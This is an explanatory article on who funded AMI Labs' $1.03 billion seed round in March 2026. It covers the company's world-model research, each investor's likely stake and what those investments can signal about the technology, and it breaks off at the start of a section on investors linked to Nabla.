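# Who funded AMI Labs' $1.03 billion round in March 2026, and what their stakes signal

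## What is AMI Labs, and how did the round come together?

Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, is an artificial intelligence company based in Paris, with offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. Its chairman is Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025. On 10 March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, about €890 million, from investors in the United States, Europe and Asia. It had about a dozen employees and no product. Oreskovic (2026) ranks the deal as Europe's largest seed round, meaning a company's first large sale of shares to outside investors, usually before it has anything to sell. Only Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI start-up, had raised a larger seed round, of $2 billion in June 2025.

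LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He joined Meta in 2013 to set up its research laboratory, FAIR, which he directed for five years, and then spent seven years as the company's chief AI scientist. By 2025 Meta was putting most of its effort into large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. That June, Meta regrouped its AI work under Alexandr Wang, the former head of Scale AI, as Paul and Rooprai reported in *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun’s AMI raises US$1.03 billion* (2026). In November LeCun told colleagues in a memo that he would leave and start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

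His explanation for leaving is fairly mild. In a later talk in Paris, which The Next Web covered in *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he said that Mark Zuckerberg had backed his research, but that Meta had focused on catching up with rivals on LLMs. He added that the most immediate uses of his work were in running factories and engines, which is not Meta's business. He was a little more critical when speaking to MIT Technology Review, calling Meta's decision to shut FAIR's robotics group a strategic mistake.

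LeCun has five co-founders. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive, sold an earlier company, Wit.ai, to Facebook in 2015 and later founded Nabla, which makes AI software for doctors. Saining Xie, the chief science officer, came from Google DeepMind and works on how computers represent images. The other three came from Meta: Pascale Fung is chief research and innovation officer, Michael Rabbat is vice-president of world models, and Laurent Solly, formerly Meta's vice-president for Europe, is chief operating officer. All six founders had worked at Meta at some point, according to French Tech Journal's *Investor & Team Explorer*, an unofficial directory of the company. The directory also lists Solly as a former chief of staff to Nicolas Sarkozy, the former French president.

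LeCun, the company's most famous scientist, does not run it. He kept his professorship at New York University and told MIT Technology Review that he dislikes managing people and would rather work on research projects. The company had 12 employees when the money arrived, according to Metz in *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*, or roughly $86 million raised per employee. It planned to reach 50 within six months, according to the technology site IO+.

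LeCun had two reasons for choosing Paris. At a conference there in December 2025, he argued that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotised by generative models" (Sifted, *Yann LeCun taps European talent for new startup*, 2025) and that this kind of research had to happen elsewhere. He also told MIT Technology Review that industry and governments wanted a credible frontier AI company that was neither Chinese nor American, and that he expected this demand to help AMI.

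### What the company proposed to build

AMI Labs works on world models. Its *Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2025), a confidential investor presentation that later leaked, defines a world model as one that takes in an observation of a system and a possible action, and predicts what the action would lead to.

For example, a robot arm might face a table with a cup near the right-hand edge. The camera image is the observation, and the action is a ten-centimetre push to the right. A good world model predicts that this push will make the cup fall, and that a push to the left will slide it towards the middle and leave it upright. A robot with such a model can plan by trying out several pushes in the model before it moves. It then compares the results with its goal and carries out the push whose predicted result comes closest.

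The hard part is deciding how much the model should predict. Suppose the cup is full of coffee. Nobody can work out where every drop will land, but a model that predicts the next video frame pixel by pixel has to place them all. LeCun argues that such a model produces a blurry average of the possible futures. In 2022 he proposed an alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA turns each frame into an abstract summary, in practice a list of numbers, and learns what the summary should contain. It then predicts the summary of the later frame instead of the frame itself. The summary can record that the cup has tipped over and the table is wet, and leave out the individual drops.

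LLMs avoid the coffee problem because a language has a finite number of words, so a model can score every candidate for the next word. LeCun's complaint is about what text leaves out. He told MIT Technology Review that an LLM cannot predict the consequences of its actions because it has no model of the world in which those consequences happen. He also estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has already taken in about that much through the eyes. This is a good argument that video is plentiful, but AMI's prospects depend on whether a machine can learn from it as efficiently as a child.

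LeCun does not dismiss LLMs altogether. In the same December speech he granted that the best AI systems could pass the bar exam, write code and win mathematics olympiads, but complained that no robot could yet do what a five-year-old can. AMI's presentation is less careful. It lists coding and mathematics among the problems that current AI reasons about well, but the next slide says LLMs "can't really reason". The claim that holds up is narrower: LLMs are a poor fit for continuous, noisy, physical data, such as the readings from thousands of sensors in a jet engine or a steelworks.

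An investor could accept the narrow claim without believing that LLMs had reached a dead end, so a fund could consistently hold shares in both an LLM company and AMI. But buying AMI's shares made sense only if the investor thought LeCun's kind of world model would win, or at least had a decent chance. Google DeepMind's Genie and Runway's GWM-1 are also world models, but they generate detailed scenes, which is the approach LeCun rejects. AMI was also not the only company working on JEPA. heise online's *World model instead of LLM* lists Meta among the companies still experimenting with it.

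As evidence, the founders pointed investors to published research systems, including V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without human labels. LeCun also described prototypes with "some level of common sense" in remarks that EDB Singapore, the city-state's economic development agency, published after the launch. He said that if a thrown ball in a video turns into a cube or vanishes, the system flags this as impossible. This is a real result, but it is a long way from being able to control a chemical plant.

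The presentation set out three stages. AMI would first operate as a research laboratory and build a video model, AMI Video, as its first flagship. It would then sign multi-year partnerships with industrial companies, partly to collect data from them, and finally turn to products. It planned to earn income by transferring technology to partners and from licensing. The first scientific milestone was to "solidify our methodology for world model architectures", so the founders were telling investors that they had not yet settled the method.

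### From €500 million to €890 million

Investors in a seed round differ in whose money they invest. A venture capital firm, such as Cathay Innovation or Greycroft, invests other people's money in young companies through funds that often last about ten years. The institutions and wealthy people who supply that money, called limited partners, usually have no say in individual deals. A family office manages the wealth of one person or family. Bezos Expeditions, for example, invests for Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. A strategic investor may want something besides a financial return, such as a customer, a supplier or early access to technology. Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models, is one example. The lead investor usually negotiates the round's terms. Co-leads share that role and don't have to supply most of the money.

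Figures for AMI first became public on 18 December 2025, when the Financial Times reported that LeCun was in early talks to raise €500 million at a valuation of about €3 billion. Reuters relayed the story in *Meta’s Yann LeCun targets $3.5 billion valuation for new AI startup* (2025), and AMI's presentation from the same month gives the same target. Also on 18 December, LeCun announced LeBrun's appointment as chief executive. The company had not officially launched, and Smith (2025) noted in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* that such a valuation for a company without revenue was adding to worries about an AI bubble.

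Two weeks earlier, LeCun had said that Meta, his employer, was a partner in AMI and not an investor, as Kantouar reported in *Meta Is a Partner, Not an Investor in AMI* (2025). He said that Zuckerberg liked the project, but that both men had come to think its possible uses reached well beyond Meta's interests. In March, LeCun told Paul and Rooprai that AMI and Meta were discussing using AMI's technology in Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses.

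Meta did not invest, though no other potential backer had followed this research as closely for as long. Its absence is hard to treat as a judgment on the science, because Meta had committed itself to LLMs, and a company can think well of a project without wanting to own part of it. However, this friendly account of the split comes mostly from LeCun, who was raising money at the time.

In late February, *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) listed Cathay Innovation, Greycroft and Hiro Capital as planning to invest, with 20VC, Bpifrance, Daphni and HV Capital as possible additions. Cathay, Greycroft, Hiro and HV became four of the five co-leads. The fifth, Bezos Expeditions, was not on the list. Becher still described a $500 million round, less than two weeks before AMI announced one of $1.03 billion.

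The final terms appeared on 10 March in the launch press release, which Cathay Capital, one of the investors, posted as *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026). AMI had raised €890 million, 78% more than its target, at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion (about €3 billion), meaning the value the company and its investors agreed on before adding the new cash. LeCun joked that the sum was too big for a seed round and that the people involved had started calling it a "coconut" round (Knees and Holtermann, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, 2026).

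If the €3 billion in the December reports was also a pre-money figure, the round nearly doubled in size while the valuation stayed the same. Founders with more willing buyers than they need can raise the share price or sell more shares. AMI seems to have sold more shares, a sensible choice for a company facing years of costs and no income. The valuation therefore looks more like the founders' opening price, which investors accepted, than the result of a bidding war. The highest valuation investors would have accepted is unknown.

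*Yann LeCun just raised $1bn* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that LeCun told journalists that week that demand was strong enough for AMI to be selective about its investors. The extra €390 million makes this believable, though founders often make such claims. If he is right, the investor list partly reflects AMI's own choices, and the founders may have valued investors' industrial contacts or nationality as much as their cash.

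The investors had been warned to expect a long wait. LeBrun said that world models could take years to get from theory to commercial use, heise online reported. Becher quotes an earlier interview in which he gave a shorter estimate for a smaller goal, "about one year to get the first things we can use in the product". LeCun gave a fuller timetable in an AFP interview carried by Columbia Gorge News. He said AMI would spend its first year on research and development, could start discussions with corporate partners within six to twelve months, and would have "fairly universal intelligent systems" in three to five years. A ten-year venture fund can wait five years for a product, but if the research runs a few years late, the fund may have to sell its shares before anyone knows whether the technology works.

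## Who invested, and what did the money buy?

AMI named 26 investors when it announced the round, counting Tim and Rosemary Berners-Lee as one, and sorted them into three groups. The table keeps the groups and order from AMI's *Official launch* (2026), a notice on its website. Most of the descriptions come from the French Tech Journal's *AMI Labs* tracker, an unofficial directory of the company's staff and backers.

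| Investor | What it is | Base |
|---|---|---|
| **Co-leads** | | |
| Cathay Innovation | Venture capital firm managing over €2.5 billion | Paris |
| Greycroft | Venture capital firm managing over $2 billion | New York |
| Hiro Capital | Venture capital firm for robotics, games, space and defence | London and Luxembourg |
| HV Capital | Venture capital firm, a backer of Zalando and Flixbus | Munich |
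| Bezos Expeditions | Jeff Bezos's family office | United States |
| **"Long-term global investors and strategic backers"** | | |
| Toyota Ventures | Toyota's venture capital arm | United States and Japan |
| New Legacy Ventures | Venture capital fund | Unclear |
| Temasek | State-owned investment company | Singapore |
| SBVA | Venture capital firm, formerly SoftBank Ventures Asia | Seoul |
| Nvidia | Maker of AI chips | United States |
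| Mark Cuban | Entrepreneur, part-owner of the Dallas Mavericks | United States |
| Association Familiale Mulliez | Holding of the family behind Auchan and Decathlon | France |
| Groupe industriel Marcel Dassault | Aviation and defence group | France |
| Sea | Technology group, owner of the shopping site Shopee | Singapore |
| Alpha Intelligence Capital | Venture capital firm for AI | International |
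| **"Additional significant participation"** | | |
| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google | United States |
| Aglaé Lab | Fund linked to the luxury group LVMH; the tracker has it as Aglaé Ventures | France |
| ZEBOX Ventures | Venture arm of the shipping group CMA CGM | France |
| Artémis | Holding of the Pinault family, owners of Kering | France |
| Xavier Niel | Founder of the telecoms group Iliad | France |
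| Publicis Groupe | Advertising group | France |
| Samsung | Electronics group | South Korea |
| Bpifrance Digital Venture | Fund of the French state investment bank | France |
| Jim Breyer | Venture capitalist, early investor in Facebook | United States |
| Tim and Rosemary Berners-Lee | Inventor of the World Wide Web, and his wife | United Kingdom |
| Mark Leslie | Technology investor | United States |

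"Co-lead" has a fairly settled meaning in venture capital, but the other two labels are AMI's own, which it does not explain. Mark Cuban is in the second group, with Nvidia and Temasek, while Samsung and Eric Schmidt are in the third. Press reports tended to list the best-known investors first, regardless of group. For example, Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) puts Nvidia and Samsung ahead of all five co-leads.

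AMI's list omits daphni, a French venture firm that the tracker describes as the "second-largest French institutional investor", apparently in this round, so the groups are not a reliable ranking by size.

Toyota Ventures invested in the round, but the carmaker itself is not listed as an investor. Preqin's *AMI Labs*, an entry in a database of private investments, wrongly lists Toyota Ventures as a co-lead. Jones Day's *Advanced Machine Intelligence raises record $1.03 billion financing round* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised AMI on the deal, names the same five co-leads as AMI.

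Nine of the 26 named investors are French, and seven or eight are American, depending on whether Toyota Ventures counts as American. But Cathay is the only French co-lead.

### The investors AMI did not name

In its notice, AMI also mentions "other investors and angels across the world" (angels are individuals who put their own money into young companies). The French Tech Journal has tried to identify these investors, and its tracker now lists 11 corporate investors, 22 venture firms and 38 individuals.

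All 11 corporate investors and nine of the venture firms are also on AMI's list. The 13 venture firms that aren't on it include Eurazeo, a French group that manages about €35 billion, and Headline, which has also backed the French LLM company Mistral AI. About 30 of the individuals aren't on it either, and most of those are French founders and fund managers.

These figures add up to 71, but some investors are counted more than once. Jeff Bezos and Bezos Expeditions have separate entries, as do three people who invested together through a small fund called Better Angle. Other investors appear on AMI's list only under a person's name. United Founders, an investment group, is listed under Maxime Paradis, the angel who announced its investment, and the venture arm of the Peugeot family office is listed under one of its staff. Nine days after the launch, the French Tech Journal's *AMI* (2026),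 an article on the company's official filings, put the number of investors at 67 or more.

Much of the tracker seems to rest on investors' own announcements, so it is better evidence of who took part than of how much they paid. Other sources also name at least two of the additional firms as investors. C4 Ventures announced that AMI was the second investment of its third fund, and SceneNow's *Shorooq Backs $1B Startup AMI Labs* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi firm Shorooq joined the round. Neither source gives the amount invested.

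Many of the unnamed investors probably invested very little relative to the size of the round. Resonance, one of the 13 extra firms, has a fund of only €50 million for all its investments. Maxime Verschoor, one of the angels, typically invests €100,000 to €200,000 in a company. If each of the 30 extra individuals had invested €200,000, their total would have been €6 million, or 0.7% of the round. Some may have invested more. Adrien Aumont, who co-founded the crowdfunding site KissKissBankBank, called AMI his biggest angel investment.

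Even a complete list of investors would not show whose money they invested. The Korean firm SBVA invested through three of its funds, and the newest has the large companies Coupang and Doosan among its limited partners (SBVA, 2026). Both companies therefore have an indirect interest in AMI, although neither is on AMI's list or in the tracker.

HV Capital may also have made a special arrangement. The law firm YPOG helped structure HV's investment, and one of its partners mentioned the job alongside earlier work on HV's "blind-pool" funds, whose investors commit money before knowing what it will buy. YPOG's team included someone responsible for bringing investors on board. These details would fit a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools several people's money into one investment, but YPOG does not say HV used one.

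### How much of AMI the investors own

The investors bought newly issued shares, so their money went to the company and not to the founders. The $3.5 billion valuation does not include that money, according to Bloomberg, Cathay Innovation, and Gide, a law firm that advised several of the American and European investors.

If AMI had 3.5 million shares before the round, a $3.5 billion valuation would make each share worth $1,000. To raise $1.03 billion at that price, AMI would have to issue 1.03 million new shares. The new investors would then own about 22.7% of the 4.53 million total shares, and the post-money valuation would be $4.53 billion. The founders and any other existing shareholders would keep 77.3%. If the $3.5 billion had included the new money, the new investors would own 29.4%.

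The 22.7% figure depends on everyone having paid the same price and AMI having issued no other shares. Start-ups usually reserve some shares for staff. If the $3.5 billion valuation already included such a reserve, the investors still own 22.7% and the reserve comes out of the other 77.3%. If AMI creates the reserve later, every existing shareholder's percentage falls, which is called dilution. A new reserve of 10% of the enlarged company would cut the investors' stake to about 20.5%.

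The size of the investors' stake is also slightly uncertain because, according to the French Tech Journal, the company's filings show that they took up only about 94% of the round, "most likely for technical reasons". If the full round was $1.03 billion, AMI had sold about $970 million of shares, and the investors own roughly 21.7%. If AMI received $1.03 billion, it must have offered nearly $1.1 billion of shares, and the 22.7% figure is still correct.

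Another database, Tech.eu's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI)*, gives the total as €884,589,422. That figure looks like $1.03 billion converted at about $1.164 to the euro, so it does not settle the question.

The missing 6% is weak evidence that AMI lacked buyers, since it had set out to raise only €500 million. The filings also show that the fundraising closed in two and a half weeks, but that probably covers the formal sale of shares and not the time investors took to decide. The talks had become public in December, nearly three months before the launch, and the tracker dates one angel's investment to January.

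Sacra's *AMI Labs*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, lists $52 million in funding for 2025. If AMI had sold shares that year, outside investors would also own part of the 77.3%. However, the profile's text describes the March 2026 deal as AMI's first disclosed round and puts the total raised at $1.03 billion. Preqin and Tech.eu also each record a single round.

AMI rearranged its shares in December 2025, when it was still called PengyouCo, according to the French Tech Journal's *Observatory*. That may have misled Sacra, though this is only a guess. The $52 million is best left out, since there is no other trace of it.

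### Who paid how much

Only two investors have made their amounts public. Luke Alvarez, who runs Hiro Capital, said in Tech.eu's *Hiro Capital boss on LeCun, Clegg, and AI investing* that the firm had invested around €50 million. That is the top of Hiro's usual range, which starts at €5 million. The money came from a new fund of more than €500 million that Hiro was still raising. SBVA announced that it had committed €30 million.

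To turn these amounts into stakes in AMI, one divides each by the €890 million total and multiplies the result by 22.7%.

| Investor | Amount | Share of the round | Share of AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiro Capital | About €50 million | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| SBVA | €30 million | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| All five co-leads, if each paid what Hiro did | €250 million | 28% | 6.4% |
| All new investors | €890 million | 100% | 22.7% |

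Hiro and SBVA together supplied 9% of the round. Nobody outside the deal knows how the other €810 million or so was divided. *Investing in AMI* (Settle and Deveney, 2026) explains why Greycroft invested but gives no amount, and YPOG gave none for HV Capital. There is no public figure for Bezos, Nvidia, Temasek, Samsung or the French state bank.

The total allows rough estimates of what the other investors paid. If each co-lead paid €50 million, the remaining €640 million came from other investors. If all of that came from the other 21 names on AMI's list, they paid an average of about €30 million each, the same amount as SBVA. But six of the 21 are private individuals (or a couple, the Berners-Lees), and they are unlikely to have all paid that much. If those six averaged €5 million, the 15 organisations would have to average about €41 million, well above what SBVA invested through three funds.

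More likely, a few investors paid far more than €50 million. They could be co-leads or investors further down the list. Bezos, Nvidia and Temasek could easily have afforded that much, but this isn't evidence that they invested it.

A stake as small as Hiro's can still pay off. If AMI issued no more shares, it would have to be worth about €11.7 billion, three times its post-money valuation of about €3.9 billion, for Hiro to triple its money. But AMI is a research company with no income, so it will almost certainly have to issue more. If later investors came to own 20% of AMI, Hiro's 1.3% stake would shrink to about 1%, and AMI would need to be worth about €14.6 billion to triple Hiro's money.

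### Control, protections and board seats

The French Tech Journal concluded from the filings that the founders retained "full control" while the investors received "classic protections". If every share carries one vote, the founders and other earlier shareholders, who together hold 77.3%, can outvote all the new investors combined, even on decisions that need a two-thirds majority. How the six founders' shares are divided among them is not public.

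"Full control" may be a slight exaggeration, though. Venture investors usually get a veto over a few important decisions, such as selling the company or creating shares that rank ahead of their own. They also tend to get a liquidation preference, which entitles them to their money back before other shareholders receive anything if the company is sold.

A liquidation preference could make a big difference at AMI. Suppose the research disappoints and a larger company buys AMI for $2 billion, less than half its post-money valuation. With ordinary shares, the investors would receive 22.7% of the price, or about $455 million. With the most common form of preference, they would get back their $1.03 billion, and the founders and staff would share the other $970 million. The preference stops mattering above a price of $4.53 billion, because 22.7% of the price is then worth more than the investors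 paid.

Neither AMI nor Jones Day has announced whether the investors have this right. French companies must file their articles of association, which can set out the rights attached to each type of share, but agreements between shareholders usually stay private. A preference would not help the investors if AMI spent the money and found no buyer.

Greycroft is the only investor reported to have a board seat. The French Tech Journal's tracker lists Dana Settle, the firm's co-founder and managing partner, as an AMI director. Settle's launch-day article does not mention a seat, so the claim rests on one unofficial source. Alvarez told Tech.eu that Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister and now a partner at Hiro, would eventually join the boards of Hiro portfolio companies, but he did not name AMI.

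For a firm with one or two per cent of the shares, a board seat is probably worth more than a slightly bigger holding. A director normally sees the accounts and hears how the research is going, months or years before there is a product to judge. A small shareholder without a seat gets only the information its contract guarantees or the founders choose to share.

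## What can an investor's stake tell an outsider?

Outsiders know less about AMI than even a small shareholder does. They have a list of names, a valuation and two amounts. To learn anything from these about whether world models will work, they have to treat each stake as a signal, an act that others can observe and use to infer something the actor believes or knows. The standard account of when such inferences are sound comes from the economics of hiring.

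Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, described an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. In his example, some applicants produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. All of them can buy education, which Spence assumes does not make them more productive, but the more productive applicants need half as much money and effort to get the same amount of it.

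Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 to raise his wage by 1, so he doesn't get the education. A more productive applicant does, because the same raise costs him only 0.75. The employer can now tell the two groups apart, even though neither group may think of education as a signal. This works for any threshold between 1 and 2. Below 1, everyone would get the education, and above 2 nobody would, so the employer would learn nothing. The signal would also fail if education cost both groups the same.

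Buying shares can separate believers from sceptics. A €30 million stake in AMI may be a bargain for a firm that gives the company an even chance of success, but it is a waste for one that gives it no chance. A stake is weaker evidence of belief when the sum is small relative to the buyer's means. Hiro Capital's €50 million is up to a tenth of its new fund, but the same sum would be a tiny fraction of Jeff Bezos's wealth. The evidence is also weaker when the buyer gets something else for the money, such as early access to technology or good publicity, because even a sceptic might buy for those reasons.

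Unlike Spence's applicants, who have the quality the employer cares about, an investor has only an opinion about whether AMI will succeed. It can sincerely bet a large sum while knowing little, so an outsider also needs to ask what the investor knew and whether it formed its own view or relied on someone else's.

An outsider can therefore apply four tests to each stake: what it cost relative to the investor's means, what the investor knew, how independent its judgment was, and what other motives it had. A stake can be strong on one test and weak on another. Hiro's ties to LeCun, for example, probably made its judgment better informed than most but less independent.

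Spence's employers also hire repeatedly, so they find out whether educated workers are more productive and adjust wages if not. AMI's observers have no comparable record to learn from, because billion-dollar seed rounds are too rare and too recent.

### The chance of success an investor needs

An investor can buy shares in AMI while expecting it to fail. Suppose AMI will one day be worth either $100 billion or nothing, and later share sales will halve each early investor's percentage. The investors bought in at a post-money valuation of $4.53 billion. If AMI succeeded, its value would rise about 22-fold, and after dilution each early stake would be worth about 11 times what the investor paid. Hiro's €50 million would become roughly €550 million.

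If the chance of success is *p*, the investor gets back 11*p* times its money on average. It breaks even when 11*p* equals 1, or when *p* is about 9%, and it then expects to lose everything 91% of the time.

Most funds want to do better than break even. A fund that wants an average return of three times its money would need AMI to have a 3 in 11 chance of success, or about 27%. That requires much more confidence in AMI than breaking even does, but it still leaves a nearly three in four chance that AMI fails.

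These percentages depend heavily on how much AMI would be worth if it succeeded. The table varies only that value and keeps the entry price and dilution the same.

| Value of AMI if it succeeds | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed to triple the money on average |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 36% | Impossible |
| $50 billion | 18% | 54% |
| $100 billion | 9% | 27% |
| $200 billion | 4.5% | 14% |

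Even a large stake from a well-informed investor is hard to interpret. The investor may think AMI will probably become a decent industrial software company, or that it has a small chance of becoming one of the most valuable companies in the world. Both beliefs can justify the same price, but they imply very different things about the technology.

The example leaves out time. Tripling money over five years returns about 25% a year, but over ten years it returns only about 12%. An investor who expects a long wait should therefore demand a higher multiple, and so needs more confidence to invest.

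It also treats failure as a total loss, though a liquidation preference might let the investors recover part of their money. If they got half of it back on average after a failure, the chance of success needed to break even would fall from 9% to under 5%, and the chance needed for a threefold return would fall from 27% to 24%.

Finally, an investor may be able to sell its shares before anyone knows whether the research works. Flapping Airplanes, an AI laboratory founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a $6 billion valuation, four times its January value (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Such gains exist only on paper until someone buys the shares. But an investor who hopes for one is betting partly on what other investors will think next year, and can do so without a firm view on world models.

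### Companies that invest for more than a return

A company with a venture arm may want more from a start-up than a profit. Its fund managers also have different incentives from independent ones, as Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian (2014) point out in *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation*. Independent funds have a fixed end and pay their managers a 2% fee plus 20% of the profits. Corporate funds have no fixed end, and their managers normally get a salary and a bonus that depends on the parent company's results. These managers can be more patient with a research company like AMI, but they also have less to gain or lose personally, so their decision to invest is weaker evidence of confidence.

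A company that invests through a venture arm may be looking for ideas. Ma found in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* that companies tend to set up venture arms after their own innovation has weakened, and to close them when it recovers. Parent companies can learn even from start-ups that fail. Zhang (2025) reports in *From Failure to Innovation* that they are more likely to cite a failed start-up's patents when those patents cover technology that is new to the parent.

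A company could therefore buy into AMI mainly to learn about world models. If it valued that knowledge at 40% of what it invested, whether or not AMI succeeded, the chance of success it needed to break even in the $100 billion example would fall from 9% to about 5.4%.

It is less clear whether corporate money is good for the start-up. Chemmanur and his co-authors found that, among start-ups that eventually went public, those with corporate investors produced 26.9% more patents in the three years before listing than those with only independent investors. Those patents also received 17.6% more citations. The researchers attribute this partly to corporate investors' greater tolerance of failure, and partly to their expertise when the start-up works in a field close to that of the investor's parent company.

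The OECD's *What is corporate venture capital and why does it matter?* (2026) describes a study of 240 corporate venture programmes and more than 44,000 start-ups. After taking corporate money, start-ups filed fewer patents than similar companies with ordinary venture investors, especially if the corporate investor came from a highly digital industry. Their patents were cited more, but so were those they had filed before the investment, which suggests that the investor had made the start-ups more visible, not necessarily more inventive. They were also more likely to be acquired, though rarely by the corporate investor.

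Other research is closer to the OECD's view. Huang and Madhavan combined the results of many earlier studies. They concluded in a 2020 summary for the Strategic Management Society that start-ups gain financially from corporate investors but seem to suffer technologically, perhaps because they struggle to protect their ideas. Wang (2024) found that corporate investment generally makes failure less likely, but that this benefit shrinks or reverses for early-stage start-ups.

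Patents are only a rough measure of an AI laboratory's progress, because its most important results may be papers and trained models. Still, the newer evidence suggests that a corporate investor is more likely to help a start-up get noticed and sold than to improve its research. For AMI, that help would affect shareholders' returns more than it would affect whether JEPA works.

### What a prominent backer changes

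Founders are often willing to pay for a well-regarded investor. Hsu (2004), in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, surveyed start-ups linked to an entrepreneurship course at MIT and found 51 that had received more than one offer in their first professional funding round, for a total of 148 offers. By comparing offers made to the same company, he could separate the effect of the investor's reputation from that of the start-up's quality.

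Founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from an investor with a lot of experience in their industry, and they sold such investors shares at a 10–14% discount. Only 43% of the 51 companies Hsu studied took the offer with the highest valuation. Hsu had few of the contracts, so he couldn't rule out that some founders turned down the highest valuation because the other terms were worse.

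If AMI's founders accepted a lower price to attract particular investors, everyone who paid that price needed a little less confidence to buy, which is a reason to be careful with the valuation. However, Hsu notes that founders with strong reputations have less need to accept a lower price for an investor's reputation, and few founders are as well known as LeCun. AMI's investors probably benefited from his reputation too, since a venture firm can promote itself with an early stake in a Turing Award winner's company.

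A prominent backer can also affect how others see a company. In *Interorganizational Endorsements And The Performance Of Entrepreneurial Ventures*, Stuart, Hoang and Hybels (1999) found that young, venture-backed biotechnology firms with prominent partners and shareholders went public sooner and at higher valuations.

The effect was much larger for companies with little history, according to *Building a Name*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where Stuart taught. Invitron was less than three years old when it went public, and the study's model predicted that having Monsanto as a shareholder would raise its market value by 91%. For Cytogen, which was six years old and had a similarly respected shareholder, the predicted gain was under 1%.

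AMI was "not yet three months old" when it announced its round, as Bloomberg noted, so its investors' names could have greatly affected how others valued it. But a drug company's high valuation at its stock-market listing proves only that other investors were willing to pay, not that its drugs worked.

Famous investors can improve a company's chances, for example by helping it to hire. *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors’ Reputation?* (Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) analyses an experiment on AngelList Talent, a website for start-up jobs. For two months in 2020, the site showed randomly selected users a badge, such as "Same Investor as Amazon", on jobs at companies with a top investor. The badge made users 30% more likely to click on a job and 67% more likely to apply. A badge for companies that had recently raised money had no significant effect. An endorsement can therefore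 be partly self-fulfilling, even if the investor knew nothing special about the company.

Greycroft's name could have helped AMI recruit, since the company planned to hire quickly. But the researchers AMI most wanted had probably heard of LeCun already, and would not have needed it to take the company seriously.

These effects are unlikely to be the same size for AMI. The average offer in Hsu's sample was $7.86 million, at an average pre-money valuation of $20.6 million, and most of the deals took place during the dot-com boom. AMI raised about 130 times as much at about 170 times the valuation. The general mechanisms are more likely to apply, because founders still choose among investors and outsiders still look for clues when a company has no results. A billion dollars also pays for years of salaries and computing power, which may help AMI more than its investors' reputations do.

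### How many judgments are behind 26 names?

A long investor list would be strong evidence if each investor had judged the company independently. Suppose that AMI starts with a 10% chance of success, and that each investor has modest skill, backing 60% of the companies that will succeed and 40% of those that will fail. One investor's decision to buy should raise the estimate to about 14%, and five independent decisions should raise it to 46%. Independent decisions by all 26 investors that AMI named would raise it to more than 99.9%.

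Nobody should be that sure about a company with no product. The error comes from assuming that the 26 investors decided independently. If one investor studied AMI and the other 25 just copied that investor, the estimate should stay at 14%.

Copying other investors, or herding, can be sensible. An angel investor with €100,000 cannot spend months assessing a new approach to AI, and may do better by following a firm that can. Hsu notes that early investors often influence who invests later, through referrals or their reputations.

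AMI's later investors had the opportunity to follow others, but that doesn't prove they did. Smith and other journalists had published the likely price in December, and the names of four eventual co-leads were public by late February.

There is some evidence that experienced investors are less easily led. *Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2014) describes an experiment on AngelList, then mainly a site for matching start-ups with investors. AngelList sent nearly 17,000 emails about 21 real start-ups to about 4,500 people, and the researchers randomly hid details about the founders, the company's growth or its existing investors.

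Showing the founders' background raised the share of readers who clicked for more information by 2.2 percentage points, from a base of 16.5%. Naming the existing investors made no significant difference on average, although people who had never invested before did respond to it. But readers who click may not invest, and the typical company in the experiment was trying to raise only $1.3 million.

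The result also points to a different problem with AMI's list, which is that investors who never copy one another can still rely on the same evidence. If most of AMI's backers invested because of LeCun's scientific record, their decisions are much weaker evidence about world models than 26 separate assessments would be, since the backers could be right about his record and still be wrong about JEPA.

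Outsiders also don't know how many investors looked at AMI and declined. In the example above, 26 independent refusals would cancel out 26 independent decisions to invest, and the estimate would go back to 10%.

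## Why did four venture capital firms lead the round?

Three of the four venture capital firms that co-led the round had ties to AMI's founders before they invested. Cathay Innovation and HV Capital had invested in Nabla, Alexandre LeBrun's previous company, and Hiro Capital had appointed Yann LeCun to its advisory board. Greycroft, the fourth, had no known earlier tie. The fifth co-lead, Bezos Expeditions, is a family office.

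AMI needed several leads partly because none of these firms could easily have led an €890 million round alone. A lead that took half the round would have paid €445 million, which is 18% of everything Cathay manages and almost 90% of what Hiro hoped to raise for its newest fund. Venture firms avoid putting that much into one company because its failure could ruin a whole fund.

Size doesn't explain why these particular firms led the round. Hiro Capital (2026) called it "heavily oversubscribed", which fits LeCun's claim that AMI could be selective. If both are right, other investors wanted a larger share of the deal, and the founders gave most of the lead roles to people they already knew.

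### The investors who followed LeBrun from Nabla

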